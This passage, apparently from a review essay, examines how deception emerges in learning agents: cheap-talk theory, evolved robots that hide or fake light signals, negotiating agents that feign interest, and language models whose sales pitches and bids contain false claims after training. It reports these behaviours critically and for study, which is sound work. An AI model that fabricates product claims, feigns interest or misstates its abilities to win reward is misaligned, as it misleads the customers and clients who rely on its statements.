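A sender can still get something close to commitment when receivers learn from the past. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024), cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion become equivalent when the receiver bases each response on previous rounds, without knowing the sender's current rule. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) finds that against such a receiver the sender can always do almost as well as with commitment, and gives an example where it does much better. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* that over a long interaction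 the two sides come to know each other's strategies, which resembles commitment. In the shop, an agent whose training counted future sales could therefore keep q slightly below 0.75 and go on selling. The selling agent above can't do this, because its training rule counts only the current sale.

### How much information survives a conflict of interest

The seller and the buyer of a bad laptop want opposite things, but often the conflict is milder. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the origin of most work on cheap talk, studies a sender and receiver who want similar but not identical actions. In the standard version, the sender observes a number x, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants an action equal to x, and the sender wants x + b, where b is the sender's bias. For example, the sender could be an agent that grades laptops from 0 to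 1 and wants customers to offer slightly too much.

Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add b to each of them. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals x lies in. The largest possible number of intervals, N, is the largest whole number that satisfies

$$2bN(N-1) < 1$$

There can be up to seven intervals with b = 0.01, four with b = 0.04, three with b = 0.08, and two with b = 0.12. From b = 0.25 upwards there is only one, which means babbling. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls this bound a hard limit for multi-agent learning that no network architecture can exceed, though it applies only to agents that have settled into an equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that interval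 equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

The case b = 0.12 shows why vague reports can be stable when exact ones are not. The boundary between the two intervals is 0.26. The receiver chooses the middle of the reported interval, which is 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high". A sender that observes exactly 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. It prefers "low" for any lower number and "high" for any higher one. A sender with a lower number could exaggerate only by saying "high", and that would lead to an action further from the one it wants than "low" would.

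Language models new to this game disclose much more than the equilibrium predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the role of the sender, told them the number, the bias and the payoffs, and collected 39,569 messages. At a bias of b = 0.12, the messages averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full disclosure), compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. The average excludes one model that broke the required format too often. The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias, and the results were almost the same whether the prompt told them to maximise their payoff or stressed honesty.

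In this study, the receiver is a statistical procedure fitted to the models' own messages. It learns to subtract the bias, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. But a person who took the stated number at face value would choose exactly the action the sender wanted. The models had not been trained on the game's payoffs, so the study doesn't show whether or how reward would change their behavior.

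Calvano and colleagues studied a biased sender that learns from reward, and proved that learning never settles into an equilibrium unless the bias is very small. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender groups the highest numbers under shared messages and keeps inflating its reports of the rest. With laptop grades, the sender starts giving a machine worth 0.4 the description that used to mean 0.5. That description loses value, so the sender moves machines worth 0.5 up to the next one. Eventually the sender hardly uses the lowest description except in random experiments, so the receiver learns nothing from it and assumes the machine is average. The sender then starts using it for middling laptops, and the cycle continues.

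Both sides did better in these cycles than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, because at any moment most messages still identified the number closely. This advantage depends on the receiver knowing the current meaning of every message. A receiver using last month's meanings would consistently overestimate the number.

### Why misleading signals persist

In the shop, misleading signals might persist even if people stop listening to them, for at least three reasons.

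Buyers may learn slowly, because most people buy a laptop every few years and rely on what others wrote about the shop. If the reviews date from when q was 0.25 and it is now 0.9, buyers who trust them lose an average of 1.2 per laptop offered, while the agent earns 0.96. Calvano and colleagues conjecture, but have not yet tested, that a receiver who lags behind the sender would lead the sender to use ever more extreme messages, and that communication might then collapse into babbling.

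Slow buyers also weaken the incentive to be honest for an agent that does care about future customers. At q = 0, each extra percentage point of misreporting earns 0.004 more per laptop, while losing a percentage point of buyers reduces earnings by 0.006. Honesty therefore earns more only if each extra point of misreporting drives away more than two-thirds of a point of buyers. People who rarely find out, or who forgive an occasional bad laptop, won't react that strongly.

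Buyers also put up with some false descriptions because they partly share the agent's interests, since both want the 60 good laptops to be sold. If a good laptop were worth 20 to buyers instead of 10, their average result would be 12 − 8q, which is positive even at q = 1, so they would go on buying however often the agent misreported. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019) models populations that repeatedly play games between senders and receivers. When lies benefit the sender at the receiver's expense, most senders end up lying and most receivers end up not believing them. When lies would hurt both sides, senders quickly learn to tell the truth and receivers learn to believe it.

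Honest senders can also keep misleading signals profitable. Suppose many shops use selling agents, and buyers can't tell the agents apart. A share m of the agents call every bad laptop good, and the rest never do. The average misreport rate is then m, so buyers gain by following the descriptions as long as m is below 0.75. Agents that misreport every bad laptop can therefore keep selling because the others are honest, even though one such agent on its own would soon have no customers.

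This explains why misreporting works, but not why honest agents remain. A dishonest agent earns 1 per laptop and an honest one 0.6. If the shops repeatedly copied agents in proportion to their earnings, the dishonest share would rise from m = 0.25 to 0.81 after five rounds, and buyers would leave. The mixture can last only if something keeps honest agents in business, such as fines or a brand that customers recognise. Among the fireflies, the honest flashes come from females of another species, which need mates however many predators imitate them.

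### A model of liars and believers

Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, studied senders and receivers who both adapt and have no interests in common. A sender observes a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies. A receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. If the receiver is wrong, the sender gains b_s and the receiver loses c_r. If the receiver is right, the receiver gains b_r and the sender loses c_s. There are as many senders as receivers, and nobody changes roles. Players occasionally compare their result with that of someone in the same role. If the other player did better, they may copy that player's strategy, and they are more likely to do so when the difference is larger.

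Let x be the share of liars among the senders and y the share of believers among the receivers. In a very large population, and up to a common scale of time, these shares change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (b_s + c_s)\,x(1-x)(2y-1)$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -(b_r + c_r)\,y(1-y)(2x-1)$$

Like q(1 − q) in the laptop gradient, the factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone does the same thing. The factor 2y − 1 becomes negative when fewer than half the receivers believe the reports. Lying then becomes less common, because a receiver who assumes the opposite of every report is wrong only when the sender tells the truth. The equations produce endless cycles in which lying spreads while most receivers believe, disbelief spreads in response, truth-telling recovers, and then belief does too.

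Real populations are finite, so the cycles eventually end. Chance eliminates one of the two strategies in one role, and since players only copy each other, it can't come back. Vieira and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting to see which role then wins. The winner tends to be the role that adapts more slowly, which in this model is the role with less at stake. This tendency becomes a certainty as populations grow. If the senders adapt faster, they settle first on a single strategy, either all lying or all telling the truth. The receivers still use both of their strategies, and the one that does better against the senders' strategy takes over. If the receivers adapt faster, the senders win in the same way.

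Slow receivers win in the model only because the senders stop changing, so this result need not contradict the point about slow buyers. A selling agent that keeps experimenting will occasionally try a description it had abandoned, and can start using it again if that increases its reward. The model ties how fast each side learns to how much it has at stake, but in the shop, speed also depends on how often each side gets to learn. A buyer's result differs by 30 between a good and a bad laptop, and the agent's by only 1 between a sale and no sale, but the agent learns from every laptop it describes and a buyer from one every few years.

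Another difference is that the senders in the model profit whenever the receiver is wrong, whereas the selling agent also profits from describing good laptops truthfully. The senders therefore gain as much from telling the truth to a receiver who disbelieves them as from lying to one who believes them. Vieira and Fontanari suggest that their result favours subtle, low-risk manipulation over high-stakes deception, for example on social media. The model includes no social network or risk of exposure, so other work would have to test that hypothesis.

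The result fits the shop better if the agent stops learning, for instance because the shop fixes the agent's policy before putting it to work. Slow buyers then have time to find out what "good" is worth, and if the shop fixed the policy at q = 0.9, they will eventually stop buying. Buyers would have to learn what "good" is worth again with each new version of the agent.

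## Experiments with robots and small neural networks

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) studied when communication evolves in simulated robots. The robots evolved misleading light signals in one of the four treatments. They started with random behavior and no language, so they had no text to copy the deception from.

### Food, poison and a blue light

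Ten robots start at random places in a square arena three metres wide. Food is near one corner and poison is near the opposite one. Both glow red, so a robot can't tell them apart from a distance. It has to drive onto the paper disc under one of them, where a floor sensor detects whether the paper is grey (food) or black (poison). A trial lasts 1,200 steps of 50 milliseconds, or one minute. A robot gains a point for every step at the food and loses one for every step at the poison. At most eight robots fit around the food, and they sometimes push each other away.

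Each robot also has a ring of blue lights that the others can see. The designers gave the light no meaning, and using it doesn't directly affect a robot's score. But a robot that shines its light while at the food may attract competitors for the eight places.

A very small neural network controls each robot. It has ten inputs: one for food, one for poison, and eight for the amounts of red and blue light in four directions. Its three outputs drive the two tracks and switch the light. Every input connects directly to every output, which makes 30 connections, each with a weight between −1 and 1. The light is on when

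$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i x_i > 0$$

where the x_i are the inputs and the w_i are the weights that connect them to the light.

Ten numbers determine when a robot signals, and they are enough to produce a misleading rule. Suppose the weight is 0.2 for red light in each of the four directions, −1 for the food sensor and 0 for everything else. Each red reading lies between 0 and 1, so together they add at most 0.8. At the food, the sum is therefore −0.2 or lower and the light is off. Everywhere else, the light is on whenever the robot sees red. It is hard to see how such a network could represent a belief about other robots, let alone an intention to change that belief.

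Floreano and colleagues ran 100 colonies of ten robots for 500 generations. After each generation, they selected 200 of the 1,000 robots, then recombined and mutated their neural network weights to produce the next 1,000. They selected either the best individuals or all the robots in the 20 best colonies, and they filled each colony with either identical or unrelated robots. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times from new random weights, and another 20 times with the blue lights disabled for comparison.

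| Robots in a colony | Selection | Score with lights, compared with disabled lights | Where robots used the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Higher | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 |
| Identical | Best individuals | Higher | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Higher | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Lower | Away from food in all 20 runs |

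In the first treatment, robots approached the light in all 12 runs where it marked food, and avoided it in seven of the eight where it marked poison. Marking food worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197 for marking poison. But no run switched from one code to the other in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signalling or only the response would have broken the match between them.

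Useful signals evolved in three treatments because a robot could benefit from helping its neighbours. When neighbours were identical, helping them helped pass on the robot's own weights. Under colony selection, a robot's weights survived only if its colony did well. Unrelated robots selected on their individual scores benefited in neither way, and they competed with their neighbours for room at the food and for a place in the next generation.

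In 17 of the 20 runs of that last treatment, robots still tended to approach lights that others shone away from the food, although one would expect them to start ignoring or avoiding those lights. If approach and avoidance were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen by chance fewer than three times in a thousand. Being able to communicate also made the colonies worse off, as they scored significantly lower than similar colonies without lights.

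Floreano and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this. Early robots blink at random. As they get better at finding food, they gather around it, so more blue light comes from near the food, and selection favours robots that approach blue light. Once most robots do, a light elsewhere draws competitors away from the food. Consistent with this hypothesis, robots that could only blink at random became attracted to the light in a further experiment. In the main experiment, the attraction declined significantly over the last 200 generations, which fits receivers slowly correcting their response, but the experiment ended too early to show whether the attraction would disappear.

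The last step of the explanation has the least support. A robot that shines its light far from the food isn't feeding at that moment, and the extra room benefits every robot that is. The colony's lower score shows that some robots lost, but functional deception also requires the signalling robot to gain, and the paper gives no figure for how much it does.

### Robots that go dark near the food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied the last treatment more closely, using a controller with 33 connections. They first made the robots blink at random, half of the time. After the second generation, the blue light was significantly stronger near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth, the robots were attracted to it. This confirmed the first half of the 2007 explanation. Biologists call such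 a light a *cue* because it informs others although it didn't evolve to do so.

Then they let the use of the light evolve, and measured how much it revealed. They divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked these by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. From these shares they calculated

$$I = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

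where H is the entropy of the four shares, a measure of how uncertain the food's direction remains, and H_max is its largest possible value. I is 0 if the food is equally often in each rank and 1 if it is always in the same one.

The value of I rose to about 0.12 in generation 16. It would have this value if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. Then the robots began to crowd each other at the food, and selection favoured those that shone less. The value of I fell sharply until generation 46. From generation 53 on, robots shone their lights less often at the food than near the poison or elsewhere in the arena.

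The receivers adapted after a delay. Their attraction to blue light rose until generation 36 and then fell until about generation 200, but it never reached zero. Mitri and colleagues measured this attraction by placing a robot near a stationary one that had its light on. After generation 36, approaches outnumbered retreats by an average of 6 per 100 tests, compared with about 20 when the lights blinked at random.

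Some robots also kept shining at the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never shone there, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that when few robots respond to the light, a robot loses little by shining at the food, so selection becomes too weak to remove the habit. In their data, selection against shining was stronger when robots responded more, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

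The number of robots at the food also matters, because their combined light can reveal the food even if each robot rarely shines. On average, robots at the food shone 12% of the time. At that rate, eight robots feeding together produce about one blue light at any moment, always in the same place. In an additional experiment, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a hundredth after generation 250. The robots then shone only 8% of the time at the food, but they gathered there more densely, and their light revealed as much as before.

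Yong (2009) reported the study as deception in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, while Mitri and colleagues write of suppressing and concealing information. Their index can't show which description is better, because it would also be high if the blue light reliably led away from the food. Robots still tended to approach the light, so following it probably helped a little. The case therefore looks closer to omission, like the selling agent's missing battery warnings, than to a false report. The 2007 robots do both, since a robot that shines everywhere except at the food withholds a true signal there and gives a false one elsewhere.

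Both results come from simulation, though Floreano and colleagues also put evolved networks into physical robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on the study of animal behavior, infers from the 2007 experiment that functionally deceptive behavior can emerge at low levels of complexity. It argues that deception alone therefore reveals little about a mind, and that comparisons between species should consider how complex a deception is and in how many situations the animal can use it.

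The same competition can arise in robots that keep learning after deployment, according to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a review by Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025). Ideally, each robot's score would be its own contribution to the group. Calculating this exactly requires comparing every possible subset of the swarm, which means 1,024 subsets for ten robots and more than a billion for thirty. Designers therefore give each robot a simpler score that it can calculate itself. If raising that score doesn't always help the group, robots may learn to communicate less efficiently because doing so gives them an advantage over their competitors. Identical robots would avoid this conflict, but keeping them identical requires a central coordinator, which such swarms lack.

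### Selfish negotiators and meaningless symbols

Conflicting interests don't always produce misleading signals. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has a private value between 0 and 10 for each type of item. The agents take turns proposing a division, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they don't agree within a set number of turns, neither gets anything. This limit varies at random between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit the agent with the last offer could demand nearly everything.

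The agents could communicate by showing each other their proposals, which were binding once accepted, or by sending strings of arbitrary symbols, which were not binding. When only the symbols were available, the proposals still determined the division, but the other agent couldn't see them. In some pairs, Cao and colleagues rewarded each agent selfishly, for its own items only. In others, they rewarded both agents for the sum of their results, which they call "prosocial". All pairs learned by REINFORCE over 500,000 batches of 128 games. The results are averages over 20 training runs, and the score is the pair's joint reward as a share of the highest possible.

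| Reward | No communication | Symbols only | Proposals and symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

With symbols alone, the selfish agents did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. They mostly repeated a single symbol whatever items they had, and took turns at random claiming all the items. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess an agent's private values from the messages. For the selfish pairs, it was right 21% of the time for one agent and 25% for the other, compared with 20% for guessing without messages. For the prosocial pairs, it was right 81% of the time for the second agent but only 26% for the first, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener.

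The selfish agents could negotiate when proposals were visible. On a scale where 1 is everything an agent could get, the agent that went first received 0.24 less than its opening proposal would have given it, and its partner gave up 0.18. The agents failed only with cheap talk, so an inability to learn the game can't explain the failure.

Cao and colleagues relate the failure to Crawford and Sobel's theory, which allows partial communication when the sender's and receiver's interests differ only slightly. They overstate the theory by reading it as predicting no communication once interests differ by a finite amount. Consistent with the theory, experiments show that competing agents learn to communicate after a slight change to the negotiation game, provided that both gain from it. The mutual gain matters because a receiver can also respond to messages that help only the sender, which is manipulation.

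Memory may also affect whether agents mislead each other. The agents in the 2018 study don't remember previous games, so neither can punish the other for a misleading message. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games would give selfish agents a reason to send messages that match their proposals, but they didn't test this.

In another experiment, one agent interacted with a community of ten, of which one or five were prosocial. A selfish agent learned to exploit the prosocial ones. When proposals were visible and the community had one prosocial agent, the selfish agent's average reward against that agent rose from 0.81 to 0.96 if the others had identifying labels. It only had to recognise a generous partner and demand more, so an agent's high score at another's expense is not evidence that it deceived anyone.

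Messages can be informative without working as signals. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents whose messages revealed what they would do next but had no effect on the other agent. Such messages can't deceive, even if they are false, because nobody acts on them. One way to test whether messages have an effect is to silence the sender and see whether the others behave differently. Lazaridou and Baroni describe training methods that reward an agent for having this influence, to encourage useful communication. Where interests conflict, such a reward could just as well favour misleading messages, since it measures influence and not accuracy.

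### Buyers and sellers that model each other

The robots and the negotiators have no explicit model of what another agent will infer. Schulz, Alon and colleagues, in *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind*, studied agents that do. The journal version, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, describes the game in detail. A buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches, infers what the buyer likes and sets prices for both fruits. The buyer then buys one of them. Its total result is

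$$r(i_1) - d(i_1) + r(i_3) - m(i_3)$$

where i_1 is the fruit it walks to and i_3 the one it buys, r is how much it values a fruit, d the distance and m the price. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The seller's reward is the price it receives.

The agents differ in how deeply they model each other. The simplest buyer chooses whatever is best at each step, and the simplest seller assumes it faces such a buyer. A more sophisticated buyer predicts what this seller will infer from its first choice and plans that choice accordingly. A more sophisticated seller expects this planning and is suspicious of the first choice, and the most sophisticated buyer plans around that suspicion.

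An example shows why the first choice becomes misleading. Suppose a buyer values apples at 8 and oranges at 2, and is 7 steps from the apple and 3 from the orange. For simplicity, assume buyers always take the better option, though in the study their choices include some randomness. The simplest buyer would walk to the apple only if it valued apples above 7, so a seller that sees it do so can charge 7 for an apple and be sure to sell one. If the buyer walks to the orange, the seller concludes that the buyer values apples below 7. If all values were equally likely at the start, the seller now expects to earn most by charging 4.25 for an apple and 5.75 for an orange.

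| First choice | Result of the walk | Price of an apple afterwards | Result of buying an apple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | +1 | 7 | +1 | 2 |
| Orange | −1 | 4.25 | +3.75 | 2.75 |

Walking to the orange is worse for the buyer at first but better overall, because it leads the seller to a false conclusion. The same is true for every buyer who values apples between 7 and 8.375. Once all of them walk to the orange, the choice of fruit carries 0.64 bits of information about the buyer's taste instead of 0.88. A seller who expects this will treat an orange as weaker evidence and charge about 4.6 for the apple, which recovers some of the loss.

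Schulz and colleagues report the same pattern in their simulations, where sophisticated buyers make their choices less informative and suspicious sellers reinterpret or discard what they observe. The summary in *A (dis-) information theory of revealed and unrevealed preferences* (Alon et al., 2022) describes sellers that dismiss buyers' behavior as "cheap-talk", which is a loose use of the term because the buyer does lose something by walking to the wrong fruit.

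The buyer is not directly rewarded for what the seller believes. Alon and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies that explicitly rewarded competing agents for hiding their intentions. However, the agents in this game meet only once and calculate their best plan from a model of the opponent, so the study doesn't show that trial-and-error training would produce the same behavior. A buyer that plans around what the seller will infer is also much closer to intentional deception than a robot with 30 connections.

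Modelling other agents more deeply doesn't always protect the receiver. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) describes a competition in which agents that investigate deception need to reason one level deeper than the deceivers to dominate them. But in *Between Prudence and Paranoia* (2023), Alon, Schulz and colleagues found that agents with too sophisticated a theory of mind became paranoid and lost both trust and reward.

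### When agents mislead and when they fall silent

The robots and the selfish negotiators both had conflicting interests and could signal without penalty, but only the robots misled each other. A likely reason is that the blue light became informative without any robot having to cooperate. Robots that gathered at the food revealed its position with their light, so receivers could gain from approaching the light even before senders had adapted. The negotiators' symbols had no initial connection to anything. A symbol could acquire a meaning only if one agent used it consistently and the other responded to it, and selfish agents had little reason to do either.

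The laptop shop would behave like the negotiators if its agent started with arbitrary symbols instead of English. Buyers who can't interpret a description don't buy, so no symbol would earn a commission and training would have nothing to reinforce. With English, buyers can already use the agent's descriptions, just as the early robots already benefited from following each other's light.

Once receivers start to respond, the outcome depends on what other information they have. The crowd of robots at the food still revealed where the food was even when most of them turned off their lights, so the light remained slightly useful and robots kept approaching it. Buyers in the shop have no such crowd to watch, so the word "good" stops being useful if the agent writes it for every laptop.

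This explanation rests on a comparison between experiments that differ in many other ways. The robots evolved in groups of ten, while the negotiators learned in pairs from individual rewards. A more direct test would reward negotiators for their joint score until they can communicate with their symbols, and then reward each one only for its own score. If the explanation is right, they should then misreport their private values until their partners stop responding to the symbols.

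## Experiments with competing language-model agents

Agents that write English already share a language, so a misleading message can earn reward from the start. But an agent may also mislead because it learned bluffs and excuses from human text, or because it is following a prompt. To show that an agent learned to mislead because it was rewarded for it, researchers have to separate the effect of reward from the effects of human text and the prompt.

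### Feigning interest in worthless items

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained neural networks to bargain in English. Two negotiators split a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private point values for the items, the whole set is worth 10 points to each of them, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The researchers first paid people to play this game, collected 5,808 dialogues and trained a network to imitate them. The network learned English only from these dialogues, so we know exactly which human text it learned from, which is rarely true of a modern language model.

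The researchers then used two methods to make the agent pursue points. In the first, reinforcement learning, the agent negotiated with a frozen copy of the imitation network and learned from its own scores using REINFORCE. They froze the copy because the language drifted away from English when both sides learned. In the second, planning, the agent drafted ten candidates before each message, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score.

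Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which their agents first showed interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as if making a concession. In their example, the agent values two hats at 5 points each, and four books and a ball at nothing. It offers its human partner the ball in return for everything else. The person refuses, the agent asks for only the hats, and the person accepts. The agent gets all 10 of its points and the person gets 6. (The person wasn't entirely candid either, having said that the ball would give them nothing when it was worth 2 points.)

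The opening demand suggests that the agent wants the books, and dropping it may have made the second offer look generous. If so, this was functional deception. But an agent that asks for nearly everything and then settles for less may simply be bargaining hard. The study has no comparison with an agent that asks for the hats straight away.

The feigned interest was probably a by-product of pursuing points, but we can't tell how much of it training produced. Misleading the partner was not part of the reward or of any instruction. Lewis and colleagues also describe the people in the dialogues as "generally honest", so imitation alone should rarely produce such moves. However, they don't report how often any version of the agent feigned interest, including the imitation network. The agent in the example also used both methods, so planning could have picked a profitable bluff from the ten drafts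 even if training had not made bluffs more frequent.

Another habit shows more clearly how human text and reward can combine. Agents that used both methods often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human dialogues such words usually came near the end, and partners rarely bargained further. The words had this effect because people used them sincerely, much as "good" has its effect in the laptop shop because of honest descriptions. An agent seeking points could then exploit that effect.

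Overall, the agents' tactics worked far less well on people than on the frozen partner, which never learned to resist them. Against the frozen partner, the agent with both methods averaged 8.3 points to its partner's 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.6 to their 4.2, while the plain imitation network averaged 4.7. People often preferred no deal to giving in, and 43% of their negotiations with the agent ended without agreement, compared with 24% for the imitation network.

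### Training models to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the laptop shop. El and Zou trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two texts. Twenty simulated people, all played by gpt-4o-mini with different personalities, read both and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to reproduce the text the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. In both versions, El and Zou prompted the models to stay true to the source material.

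GPT-4o then judged texts about 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. It flagged sales pitches that might count as unfair or deceptive trade practices, and campaign statements and posts with numbers that weren't in the source. The table shows the results for training with text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate in direct contests with the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points.

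| Task | Model | Gain | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The untrained models produced some flagged texts despite the instruction to stay true to the source. Those texts came from pretraining and the prompt, so only the changes after training can be due to the audience. Five of the six changes are increases. Llama's posts became more popular while their share of new numbers fell, so competition doesn't always have the same effect.

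In the abstract, El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from the version trained without text feedback and the deception figure from the version trained with it. The 14% rise is also small in absolute terms, from about 23 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times. In two of the three rounds it flagged 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other round.

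The evidence from a second audience is better. El and Zou described this audience to gpt-4o-mini by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by personality. The share of Llama's pitches that were flagged rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training, or from about 25 pitches to 37, and each of the three scores after training was higher than any of the three before. Other effects disappeared with this audience. For example, the share of campaign statements with new numbers did not change on average.

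The judge's flags are also an imperfect measure of whether anyone was misled. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A buyer might act on that fabrication. But the test for new numbers would flag a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere, and would miss a false statement without numbers. For the sales pitches, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human annotators on 18 of 20 examples.

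False claims can explain very little of Llama's success in sales. With the first audience, the extra flagged pitches made up 0.3% of the total, so even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain sale, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. With the second audience, they would account for at most 1.1 of 7.1 points. Most of the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 choices, but probably for the same mostly harmless reasons. The false claims may be a side effect of a livelier style that sells, in which case some are errors and not functional deception. El and Zou could test this by checking whether flagged pitches won more often than unflagged ones, but they do not report this comparison.

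Choosing between two texts also limits how fast a habit can spread. Before training, 1.66% of Qwen's posts contained new numbers. Even if such a post had won every time against one without them, its kind would have made up only

$$1 - (1 - 0.0166)^2 = 3.3\%$$

of the preferred posts. After training on the preferred posts alone, the share was 4.0%, and with text feedback it was 4.8%. So the audience's choices may not explain the whole rise, although with only 17 such posts at the start, chance could account for some of the excess. Another possible cause is the training itself. A model that trains on its own outputs may follow the instruction to stay true to the source less closely, whichever outputs it trains on. El and Zou had no control model trained on randomly chosen texts, which would have shown how large that effect is.

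Of the experiments with large language models, this one still gives the best evidence that false claims can arise as a by-product of training. Although the models were told to be accurate and were trained only on what the audience preferred, false claims became more frequent in most cases. The effect on sales was small, but the models went through only one round of selection. If the number of Llama's pitches with false claims increased by 14% in every round, it would double about every five rounds. As with the selling agent's misreport rate, a slow start is weak evidence of where longer training would end.

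### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of learning, in which the model's weights never change. Two language-model agents compete for a contract in a simulation called the Bidding Arena. A client publishes its requirements, and each bidder has a private profile with its true skills, costs and delivery times. After a contest, the agent receives the result and the client's feedback, reflects on its strategy and rewrites its own instructions. The study covers 50 scenarios and six models that ranked among the best in October 2025.

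In some sessions, the prompt permits misrepresentation. In the others, it includes instructions for the bidder to highlight its strengths and persuade the client, but nothing about honesty. The table shows the single-message contests without permission to deceive, before and after the agent revised its instructions.

| Model | Sessions with a falsehood | Falsehoods per session | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
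| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 | 6% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 | 4% → 36% |
| Grok 4 | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 | 10% → 40% |
| Qwen3 Max | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 | 4% → 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 | 2% → 32% |

Between 84% and 94% of sessions contained a falsehood before the agents had adapted to anything. Learning in the arena can't have caused these falsehoods, so they must come from pretraining and the design of the game. In the scenario that Ying and colleagues print in full, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs at least $6,500, so neither can meet both conditions. Each bidder's prompt includes a reminder that the client sees only what the bidder says, not its profile. The client's instructions are to consider whether a bidder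 explicitly promised to meet the requirements. Bidders face no penalty for a false promise, because the game ends when the client chooses, before any project could run late or over budget.

The revision raised the share of sessions with a falsehood by 4 to 8 percentage points, about as much as explicit permission to deceive had raised it before any revision. This is weak evidence that the models learn to deceive, but very strong evidence that they misstate their abilities when a game rewards it.

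Even the high starting figures are in doubt. In contests with one message per bidder, the share of messages containing a falsehood should equal the share of sessions containing one, but Ying and colleagues report 36% to 64% for messages and 84% to 94% for sessions. They don't explain the difference. If the lower figures are right, up to 64% of a model's bids contained no falsehood.

The win rates have a similar problem. The client must name one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, as they do in the contests with several messages. In the single-message contests, however, the first bidder won between 2% and 10% of the time, depending on the model, and the second between 0% and 4%. We therefore can't tell what the large increases in the table measure. An agent as good as its rival would win half its contests, and none of the six reached that after revising its instructions.

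An increase in falsehoods can't explain the extra wins either. Without permission to deceive, the models won at least four times as often after the revision but told at most half a falsehood more per session. With permission, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56% while its falsehoods per session fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. The agents may have learned to tell more effective falsehoods, or learned from the client's feedback what to emphasise.

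Ying and colleagues compared this neutral reflection with two guided versions, using ten scenarios and three models. For deception guidance, they told the agents to win at all costs. For honesty guidance, they told the agents not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation. The prompt still permitted deception in all three versions, so the honesty-guided agents had conflicting instructions.

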